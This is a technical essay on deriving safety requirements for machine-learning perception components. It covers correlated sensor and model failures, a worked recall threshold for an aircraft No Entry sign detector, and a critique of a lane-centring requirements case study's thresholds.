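*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses an AND gate to multiply the failure probabilities of two independent sensing systems. If each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴, as with the two hardware sensors described earlier, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁸.

Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as heavy fog or the same labelling mistake in their training data. Then:

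> P(both fail) = 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

That is about 500 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, and making each channel ten times more reliable would improve the pair only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. To get back to 10⁻⁸ with the same 5% share, each channel would have to fail no more than once in five million times.

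### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way do fail independently. In their experiment, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 students at two universities worked without communicating, each writing a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before running on a million random cases. Programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometric calculations.

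Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

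Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million when the researchers tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. The gain can be larger with other software. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a second part of the technical notes on assurance, cites experiments in which a diverse pair of programs failed 10 to 100 times less often, on average, than a single one.

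### How often neural networks and sensors fail together

Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that it is hard to make ML components truly dissimilar and to estimate how many shared failures dissimilarity would prevent.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of networks that classified small images. Even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting values, the correlation was close to 0.6. For two channels with the same failure probability p and correlation ρ,

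> P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each network fails with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is roughly ρ × p. A second network with a correlation of 0.6 would therefore prevent only about 40% of the first one's failures. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them different simulated sensors worked better, though the combined system still performed worse than it would have if the networks had failed independently.

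Nagao and Machida (2026) counted the errors that object detectors shared in simulated driving scenes, including misses and false detections (*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*). One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects. When they added a second model, both were wrong on the same 9.6% of objects, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have given at most about 3.4%. All five models in the main test were wrong on the same 4.4%. They report that models with different architectures generally share fewer errors, but the worst of the 21 pairs tested, with 15.8% shared errors, combined two different architectures.

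Language models also tend to make the same errors, which matters if one model checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. A team therefore can't assume that upgrading both models will make their errors more independent.

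Different kinds of sensor should share fewer weaknesses. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same real driving scenes. The results for pedestrians were:

| | Lidar detects | Lidar misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Camera misses | 20.8% | 37.1% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 29.4% of pedestrians, but they actually both missed 37.1%. The miss rates are high partly because the data include distant and hidden people. Distance is a shared cause of misses, since both detectors do worse on faraway objects. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same 5.2% of all objects, compared with the 2.9% expected under independence.

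These ratios of 1.3 and 1.8 are small only because the individual miss rates are so high. The correlation within 10 metres is about 0.16. If two channels that each fail once in 10,000 times had the same correlation, they would fail together about 1,600 times as often as independent ones. The correlation might not hold for such rare failures, but assuming independence is no safer.

A team can write the dependence into the requirement instead of assuming either one. In the earlier example, if the ML component misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the second channel would have to detect at least 99.2% of those missed. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector found 49% of all pedestrians but only 36% of those the camera detector had missed. Testing such a requirement takes many examples of the ML component's misses, which become harder to collect as the component improves.

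## From a failure budget to a recall threshold: an aircraft sign detector

A failure budget limits how often a component may fail in use, but developers train and test neural networks against figures such as recall. Pai derives a recall threshold from a failure budget for a network that spots No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and believes this is the first systematic connection between the two. The calculation is short enough to check in full. It assumes that the network's misses in successive images are independent, and the result changes by orders of magnitude if they are not.

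### The alert and its budget

No Entry signs keep taxiing aircraft out of places such as one-way taxiways and crossing roads. In Pai's example, a camera films the way ahead, and a neural network classifies each image by whether it contains a sign. Ordinary software then examines 12 successive outputs to decide whether to confirm a sign. If it does, a controller alerts the crew. The ML component consists of the network and the software directly before and after it. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

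The number 12 depends on the distance the aircraft needs to stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 m/s². At 30 knots, it covers 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. Detection has to start 85 metres from the sign, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. Twelve images in that time is about ten a second.

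*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) had already assessed an earlier version of this system. It rated the loss or malfunction of the alert as minor because pilots look out for signs anyway, so the alert only adds protection when they are distracted. The limit for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

This rating depends on how the aircraft uses the detector. For a similar network, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns level D, the level for minor failures, to software that only shows signs to the pilots. It assigns level C to a monitor that triggers cockpit alerts or automatic braking, and level B or A to fully autonomous taxiing. Under that scheme, Pai's alert could be level C, which has a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

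A fault tree divides the limit of 10⁻³ per hour among the possible causes of a faulty alert, including the cockpit warning system, the controller, random hardware failures and the ML component. It allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, a tenth of the 4 × 10⁻³ allowed over the assumed four-hour flight. The aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so dividing 4 × 10⁻⁴ by two gives the component's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a budget per taxi operation, but it makes more sense as a limit for each encounter with a sign, because the halving already accounts for the second sign. Under that reading, the component may miss one sign in 5,000.

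Pai also corrects the fault tree. The earlier assessment treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing because the network did not recognise the sign, even when every part of the system is working.

### Six detections in twelve images

Pai's confirmation rule requires a detection in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the number of misses M follows the binomial distribution:

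> P(M = m) = C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The failure probability is the sum of these terms from m = 7 to m = 12. For a miss probability of 0.1:

| Misses | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 to 12 | Four further terms | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 or more | Sum | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

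The component would miss about one sign in 20,000, which uses a quarter of its budget. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, the highest miss probability the budget allows under this rule.

Other rules would allow other miss probabilities.

| Detections needed | Highest miss probability per image | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 5 of 12 | 0.173 | 0.827 |

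Pai, who solved the equation graphically, gives a slightly higher range for these three rules, from about 0.087 to 0.177. A rule that requires fewer detections can work with a weaker network, but fewer false detections are then enough to trigger a false alert.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss probability of up to 0.19. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each event is rare, but here there are only 12 images and about one in five is a miss. With their values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the original budget and is twice the halved one.

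The formula makes a much stricter safety target look easy to meet. If the alert were rated major, the failure budget would shrink by a factor of 100, to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Under the rule of six, the network could still miss 6% of images, about half the 12.4% that the original budget allows. Failure takes at least seven misses, so halving the miss probability divides the largest term in the formula by about 2⁷, or 128. This large reduction depends entirely on the assumption that misses are independent.

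### From miss probability to recall and sample size

A miss probability of at most 0.1 is the same as a recall of at least 0.9. The main requirements then form a chain from the component down to a figure developers can measure.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ML component | The probability of failing to confirm a sign is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Confirmation software | It confirms a sign when at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection |
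| Network in use | The true miss probability per image is at most 0.124 |
| Network in testing | Recall on the test data is at least 0.9 |

Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per sequence, which is the expected number of misses in 12 images plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. This allows two misses in a sequence but not three. A network with a 10% chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would have three or more misses in 11% of sequences. If the requirement were worded as a limit on every sequence, that network would fail it despite meeting the other requirements.

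The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 leaves room for sampling error in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a sample size that is large enough:

> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent images, ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger difference. Pai chooses 0.001 for δ. For ε, Pai takes half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012. The calculation is then:

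> ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

Rounding up gives 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss probability is very unlikely to exceed 11.2%. At 11.2%, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is half the budget.

Pai notes that this sample size is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution. With the same δ and ε and a miss rate near 10%, a normal approximation to the binomial gives only about 6,800 images. Using the whole distance of 0.024 as the tolerance would also reduce the Hoeffding figure to 6,599 images but leave no margin.

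All these figures are for independent images from a representative sample. A camera taking ten images a second records 26,393 images in 44 minutes, but 12 images from one approach show the same sign in the same light, so they are not independent. To get independent images, a team would take one from each of 26,393 approaches. The team could measure recall well from those images but could not tell whether misses cluster within an approach.

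The requirements also set no limit on false alarms, even though a network could achieve perfect recall by reporting a sign in every image. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false positives and wrong classifications.

### When misses come in clusters

The data requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* list conditions that the images must cover, including airport, weather and time of day. None of these normally changes within 1.2 seconds. If fog hides a sign in the first image, it will probably hide the sign in the next 11.

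Independence over time is nevertheless a common assumption. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) also assumes it in a fault tree for automatic braking. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, reject it for the software that combines a car's detections over time. They argue that lasting features of an object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. In one recording, a lidar detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. If misses were assumed to be independent and to occur at a rate of 5%, the calculated probability that the car was still there would fall from 99.9% to 11%. With a model that allows for persistent misses, the probability is 87.5%.

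Runs of misses can be much longer than that. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a real driving scene in which a detector missed the vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all vehicles would miss 38 times in a row only once in 275 billion attempts.

The worst case for the sign detector is perfect correlation, where the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none. The network still misses each image with probability 0.1, so it misses all 12 with probability 0.1. The component therefore fails with probability 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

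For cases between independence and perfect correlation, statisticians often use the beta-binomial distribution. It gives each approach its own miss probability, low in good conditions and high in bad ones, and treats the 12 images as independent once that probability is fixed. The miss probabilities of the different approaches follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies the model to votes among a language model's answers, calculates the parameters from the average probability p and the correlation ρ between any two trials:

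> α = p(1 − ρ) / ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ) / ρ

For a miss probability of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1. The probability of exactly m misses is then:

> P(M = m) = C(12, m) × [α(α + 1)…(α + m − 1)] × [β(β + 1)…(β + 11 − m)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + 11)]

For seven misses, the first bracket is 0.9 × 1.9 × … × 6.9 = 3,858. The second is 8.1 × 9.1 × … × 12.1 = 99,990, and the denominator is 9 × 10 × … × 20 = 6.034 × 10¹³. This gives:

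> 792 × 3,858 × 99,990 / (6.034 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻³

Eight misses add 2.1 × 10⁻³, and nine to 12 misses add 1.0 × 10⁻³. The total is about 8.1 × 10⁻³, or one missed sign in 123. Repeating the calculation for other correlations, always with a recall of 0.9, gives:

| Correlation between images | Failure probability | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.011 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
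| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 220 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

Pai gives no measured correlation for the sign detector, so 0.1 is only an illustration. But even a correlation of 0.011 uses up the whole budget, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are very unlikely to be so weakly correlated.

### Possible remedies

Meeting the budget by improving the network would be hard. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, the miss probability would have to fall to about 0.009, which means a recall of 0.991 instead of 0.9.

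More images per approach would help, but not enough to meet the failure budget. *Odds Law* (2026), which analyses voting among solvers that share causes of error, gives the effective number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.1, 12 images are equivalent to about 5.7 independent ones, and no number of images is equivalent to more than ten. Even with unlimited images, if detections are still required in half of them, the beta-binomial model gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻³, nearly 15 times the budget. A faster camera would probably do worse than this, because images taken closer together are more alike.

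Changing the confirmation rule is easier. If two detections in 12 images were enough, the component would fail only when the network missed the sign in 11 or 12 of them. At a correlation of 0.1, that happens with probability 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the budget without any change to the network. However, the new rule would produce more false alerts. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of images that don't contain one, and these errors are independent. The chance of a false alert from any 12 images then rises from about one in a billion under the rule of six to about six in 1,000 under the rule of two. Correlated false detections would change both figures. No rule that counts detections can help on an approach where the network never detects the sign.

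A second network can make missed signs more common, depending on how the system combines them. The design in *Runway Sign Classifier* runs two networks with different architectures, trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor suppresses the output if they disagree about the type of sign or place it too far apart. As with SMIRK's radar and camera, a miss by either one blocks a detection. If each network independently missed 10% of images, at least one would miss 19% of them. If the confirmation software counted each suppressed output as a miss, the rule of six would fail with probability 2.9 × 10⁻³, about 14 times the budget, even if misses were uncorrelated over time.

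Pai calls the single-channel design the weakest for both reliability and safety, and therefore a conservative basis for requirements. That holds if the alternative adds a second channel that can confirm a sign on its own, but not if it requires both networks to agree.

### What the requirements still protect

Pai responds to the problem of correlated images by saying that the binomial model is only for specifying requirements, and that testers must verify the component with dependent data. Pai adds that random misses fall between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is consistently wrong. Pai concludes that the requirements meet the budget "by construction".

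The first part of this reply is sound, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ remains in the list and testers have to check it on realistic sequences. The argument from construction is weaker. Independent misses at the permitted rate would meet the budget, but a network with the same miss rate can concentrate its misses in a few approaches. The detector in the earlier example fails only when the sun is low behind the sign. If that happens on 2% of approaches and lasts for all 12 images, recall is 98%, far above the required 90%, but the component misses 2% of signs, which is 100 times its budget.

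A recall of 0.9 isn't necessary either. A network that detected the sign in every second image would have a recall of only 0.5, but it would always produce six detections in 12 images and so never miss a sign. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Even with a low detection probability, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. Raising the share of moments with a detection reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%.

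The per-image threshold is still useful during development because a team can measure recall after every training run and reject clearly inadequate networks early. To support a claim about missed signs, the threshold needs a justified link to whole sequences of images. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, calls this a linking expression. This expression bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. It can differ between conditions, so the sign detector might need one expression for clear weather and another for fog.

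Another approach is to build a margin for dependence into the detection probability. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does this for a mobile robot, using a cautious detection probability to allow for correlation over time. The margin then needs its own evidence, because the table of correlations shows that a small error in the assumed dependence can push the failure probability over the budget.

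Test reports can also show clustering directly. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends reporting missed dangerous events as well as error rates per frame, with uncertainty intervals calculated over blocks of time. For the sign detector, an event would be one approach to one sign, and the main requirement could read:

> When the aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign, the rate at which the ML component fails to confirm the sign shall be below 1 in 5,000 encounters in each stated combination of weather and light.

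This wording limits missed signs whether the misses are scattered or clustered, and prevents good results in clear weather from offsetting bad ones in fog. It also takes far more images to verify than recall does, because all 12 images of an approach count as a single trial.

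## Errors that persist: a lane-centring case study

The sign detector has about a second to confirm each sign before the encounter ends. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes automated lane centring as continuous sideways control that keeps a car in its lane. Because lane centring has no separate encounters to count, a requirement has to limit how long an error lasts. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly argues that a requirement to detect pedestrians is incomplete until it states how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate.

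In their lane-detection case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues at the University of York set such a limit and derived thresholds for a model from it. They explain enough of the derivation for a reader to repeat parts of it. The chain of requirements is clear, but several of its numbers don't follow from those higher in the chain.

### From lane departure to model thresholds

The car in the study is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway. An ML model finds the lane markings in each camera image, or frame. A lane tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers the car.

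| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car leaves the safe drivable area less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour |
| Perception | The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the permitted probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | When it has no current detections, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds |
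| ML component | Four requirements limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and runs of frames without a detection |
| ML model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, precision is above 0.995, and the mean squared position error is below 0.66 m |

A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 29 centimetres. In the component requirements, 0.94 seconds is 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. Perception gets just under half of the system's failure budget. Shahbeigi and colleagues cite earlier work for the budget and the failure rates they used to divide it, but they don't show how they calculated 0.66, 143 or 4.7 × 10⁻⁹.

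### Why the older templates fell short

Engineers often write requirements from a template to avoid missing conditions and ambiguous wording. In 2009, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published one of the best known, *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*. An EARS requirement has an optional precondition ("while"), an optional trigger ("when"), the name of the system, the word "shall" and a response. This works well for an engine controller that must switch on its anti-icing in icing conditions. For the lane detector, it produces the requirement quoted in the first section, that the detector shall pass on the positions it finds whenever markings are visible. EARS has no slot for how accurate the positions must be or how long they may be wrong.

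FRET, a NASA tool, is stricter. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and the tool translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, which other software can then analyse. Shahbeigi and colleagues built their own template on FRET's, but judged that FRET alone could not express ML requirements because it was designed for deterministic components. That was a fair criticism of the version they cite, but two months after they presented their paper, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added a field for probability in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. With it, they could express 334 of the 391 requirements they had collected, including all 21 for an aircraft perception system with learned components.

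Mavridou and colleagues put the new probability field after the condition, so that the probability applies only when the condition holds. If the probability came first, the requirement would read "with probability above 0.99, if the runway is blocked, the detector reports it". If something blocks the runway on one landing in 1,000, a detector that never reports anything would comply, because 99.9% of landings have nothing to report.

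The extended FRET can also limit how long an error lasts. In slightly smoother English than the tool accepts, the 143-frame limit would be:

> Whenever the position error exceeds 0.66 m, the lane detector shall with probability above 0.9999 within 143 frames satisfy a position error of at most 0.66 m.

The 0.9999 is a placeholder. It applies to each occasion when the error is too large, so a team would have to convert the hourly budget into a probability per occasion. FRET still has no fields for the test data or statistical confidence.

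### One requirement rewritten

The York template has slots for what EARS leaves out. The wording below is illustrative and uses the study's numbers. The right-hand column forms a single requirement when read from top to bottom.

| Slot | Wording |
|---|---|
| Context | On a straight, dry highway in daylight, |
| Condition | when both lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | the distance between the detected and true positions of each marking |
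| Relation | shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | with a failure probability below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, |
| Confidence | which testing shall establish with 95% confidence. |

A detector that regularly misplaced a marking by two metres for several seconds at a time would satisfy the EARS version but not this one. The context covers one part of the operational design domain, and the team would repeat the requirement for the other parts.

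The last slot needs a better definition. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe confidence both as when the condition must hold, for example always or at least 90% of the time, and as uncertainty about the requirement, which is a different thing. If "90%" means a share of operating time, the detector may break the requirement for six minutes in every hour, and the failure probability in the slot above becomes meaningless. The illustration uses confidence in the statistical sense of how sure the testers are.

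The limit on consecutive errors also has a gap, because the count returns to zero after one correct frame. A detector that repeatedly got 143 frames wrong and then one right would comply while being wrong 99.3% of the time. The limit therefore needs to be paired with another, either on the overall share of errors or on errors within a window, like SMIRK's one miss in five images. The York study's accuracy threshold is an overall limit.

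Stating the limit in seconds would also be safer. If the manufacturer fitted a 30-frame-a-second camera, 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds, so the unchanged requirement would let the car travel 148 metres with a badly wrong position.

### A detector that is blind four frames in five

The tracker can extrapolate for 94 frames, so one component requirement demands that runs of frames without a detection be shorter than that. Shahbeigi and colleagues convert this into a limit on the share of such frames, 0.798. They don't show the calculation, but the number matches a simple one:

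> 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

If each frame independently lacks a detection with probability 0.798, the probability that 94 frames in a row all lack one is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the paper uses as its target in a neighbouring calculation. The limit therefore allows a model to find no marking in about four frames out of five.

The same step contains a smaller mistake. The calculation covers one run of 94 frames, but an hour contains 360,000 frames, and a run can begin at almost any of them. Even with independent frames, a model at the limit would leave the tracker without detections for too long about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If each such run counted as a failure, the rate would be about 9,500 times the perception budget. Correcting this lowers the permitted share only from 0.80 to 0.72, because raising the share to the 94th power makes even a poor detector look safe.

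The main problem is the assumption that errors in successive frames are independent. At 100 frames a second, worn paint or glare hides a marking from many frames in a row. The count also includes frames in which the model correctly reports no marking, such as those from an unpainted stretch of road, where the tracker still has to extrapolate.

### The bound of 0.027 and the threshold of 0.889

For wrong detections, Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for dependence between errors. They assume that each error makes the next one more likely, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and require the probability of 143 errors in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial error probability must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

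The paper doesn't print the equation, but multiplying the growing probabilities reproduces the result:

> P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P ≈ 0.027

However, some of the probabilities in this product exceed 1, which is impossible. Starting from 0.027, the terms pass 1 at the 76th frame, and the last one is about 27. If the terms are capped at 1, the same equation gives P ≈ 0.24, and the bound on accuracy falls from 0.973 to 0.76.

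Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the accuracy threshold at 0.889 instead of adopting either figure. This permits about four times as many errors as their own bound, and they explain that they balanced the bound against safeguards in the architecture and results from offline validation. That could justify the choice, since a tracker that rejects sudden jumps in position, for instance, would stop some errors from reaching the controller. But they don't name the safeguards or calculate their effect, so nobody can tell whether 0.889 is too strict or too lenient.

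Accuracy alone can't settle the matter, whatever the threshold. Suppose the model is wrong in 11.1% of frames, the most the threshold permits, and that after a wrong frame the next one is wrong with probability r. An hour then contains 39,960 wrong frames in 39,960 × (1 − r) runs, and a fraction r¹⁴³ of those runs last longer than 143 frames.

| Chance that a wrong frame follows a wrong frame | Average length of a run | Runs longer than 143 frames, per hour |
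|---|---|---|
| 0.111 (independent errors) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹³² |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 1.3 |

All four models have the same accuracy. The budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ is used up when r is about 0.82, where the average run of errors lasts less than 0.06 seconds. Real errors are probably worse than this, since a stretch of bad weather could produce much longer runs than a constant r would.

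The study has a separate rule for systematic failures, such as a blind spot or a gap in the training data. If testers find any reproducible failure in validation, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team must go back through the safety process. No model could pass if this rule were applied literally, because a fixed model repeats its errors, so all of the 11.1% that the accuracy threshold permits are reproducible. The rule makes sense only for errors that recur across a recognisable kind of situation, such as wet roads at night, and the team would have to define those kinds before testing.

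### Recall, precision and position error

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive minimum recall and precision from two of the limits above. Frames without a detection may make up at most 0.798 of the total, and wrong frames at most 0.027. They report that recall must exceed 0.910 and precision 0.995, based on exploring the valid combinations.

The two limits don't lead to those figures. At least 0.202 of all frames must contain a detection. In the worst case for recall, all of these detections are correct and all the errors are misses, so recall is 0.202 / (0.202 + 0.027), or 0.882. In the worst case for precision, all the errors are false detections, so precision is 0.175 / 0.202, or 0.866. A split of about 2% misses and 0.1% false detections would produce both published thresholds, but the paper doesn't mention such a split.

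The thresholds don't guarantee the limits either. On a highway where every image shows a marking, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 is wrong in 9.4% of frames, more than three times the 2.7% that the derivation started from. No model that meets both thresholds can have a higher error rate, so its accuracy is always at least 0.906 and the separate accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant.

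Precision also counts all false detections equally. In the study's hazard analysis, a false marking closer to the car than the real one is among the most dangerous errors, because it can make the car steer away from a line that isn't there, while a false marking further away is less serious. A team could set separate limits for the two.

The paper's last model requirement limits the mean squared error in position to 0.66 m, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² would allow a root-mean-square error of 0.81 m, which is more than the perception requirement permits. The limit may have been meant for the root-mean-square error itself. Even then, a model that was off by 10 cm in nine frames out of ten and by 2 m in the tenth would pass, with a root-mean-square error of 0.64 m. If the bad frames came in a row, the car could leave its lane.

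### What a trace link can establish

Traceability means that a reader can follow each requirement up to the hazard it addresses and down to the test that checks it. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), 19 practitioners at five companies reported difficulty breaking requirements down and keeping them traceable. Shahbeigi and colleagues call their work the first detailed case study of effective, traceable requirements for an ML component, although Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, had already called for a model's safety to be based on explicit requirements.

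The lane-centring study includes a useful table that links every model threshold to a component requirement, a perception requirement and the paragraph that justifies the derivation. The table makes it much easier to discover that the recall threshold depends on a limit that assumes independent frames.

A link records only that somebody derived one requirement from another. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) explains that the links between parent and child requirements in FRET likewise only organise them and have no logical force. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, York's own guidance on autonomous systems (SACE) requires a team not only to link requirements but also to explain why the lower ones are adequate and sufficient. For the lane detector, this would mean showing that any model with the required recall, precision and position error keeps long errors within the hourly budget. The table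 of runs shows that no such argument can succeed without a limit on how errors cluster.

Shahbeigi and colleagues had a tight page limit and deferred the full derivations to a follow-up paper, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The group's nearest later work, *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), proposes a general method for deriving requirements from a causal model of a system and its surroundings, which is a different task from justifying 0.66 metres or 143 frames.

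Until those derivations exist, another team could reuse the study's chain and template but should not copy its thresholds. That team could test the perception requirement directly by recording whole drives and counting how often the position error stays above the limit for too long.

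## Defining the concepts, conditions and data behind a requirement

To count errors over whole drives, a team needs the correct answer for every image. For a lane marking, the answer is its position on the road. For a pedestrian detector, people must first agree on who counts as a pedestrian, which conditions the requirement covers and which images belong in the test. If any of these changes, the same model can go from passing to failing.

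### What counts as a pedestrian

Most people would call someone walking along a pavement a pedestrian, but they might disagree about a child on a scooter, a wheelchair user or a road worker standing in a trench. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and Uber's software never classified her consistently. Even where people agree, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a person.

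*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) describes such concepts as hard to specify. ML suits them because a model can learn from examples without a definition, but a safety assessor then has no definition to check the model against. Rahimi proposes compiling a widely accepted benchmark of what a concept includes, then using it to find gaps in the data and the model. If the benchmark lists wheelchair users and the training images contain none, the team can see the gap before training. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework, by Barzamini and Rahimi, that evaluates datasets this way.

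Salay and Czarnecki suggest partial specification, in which engineers write down the properties they can define and leave the rest to the data. For example, they can describe a pedestrian as a wireframe, a stick figure whose joints bend only in certain ways. SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in mid-air works similarly. A team can check labels and outputs against both rules, although neither defines a pedestrian. On outputs, such rules are better at removing false alarms than at preventing misses, because rejecting an impossible pedestrian doesn't help to find a real one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also consider it hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient.

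Without a full definition, the people who label the images decide what the concept means. The survey describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. A tool that helped them organise their labels improved consistency.

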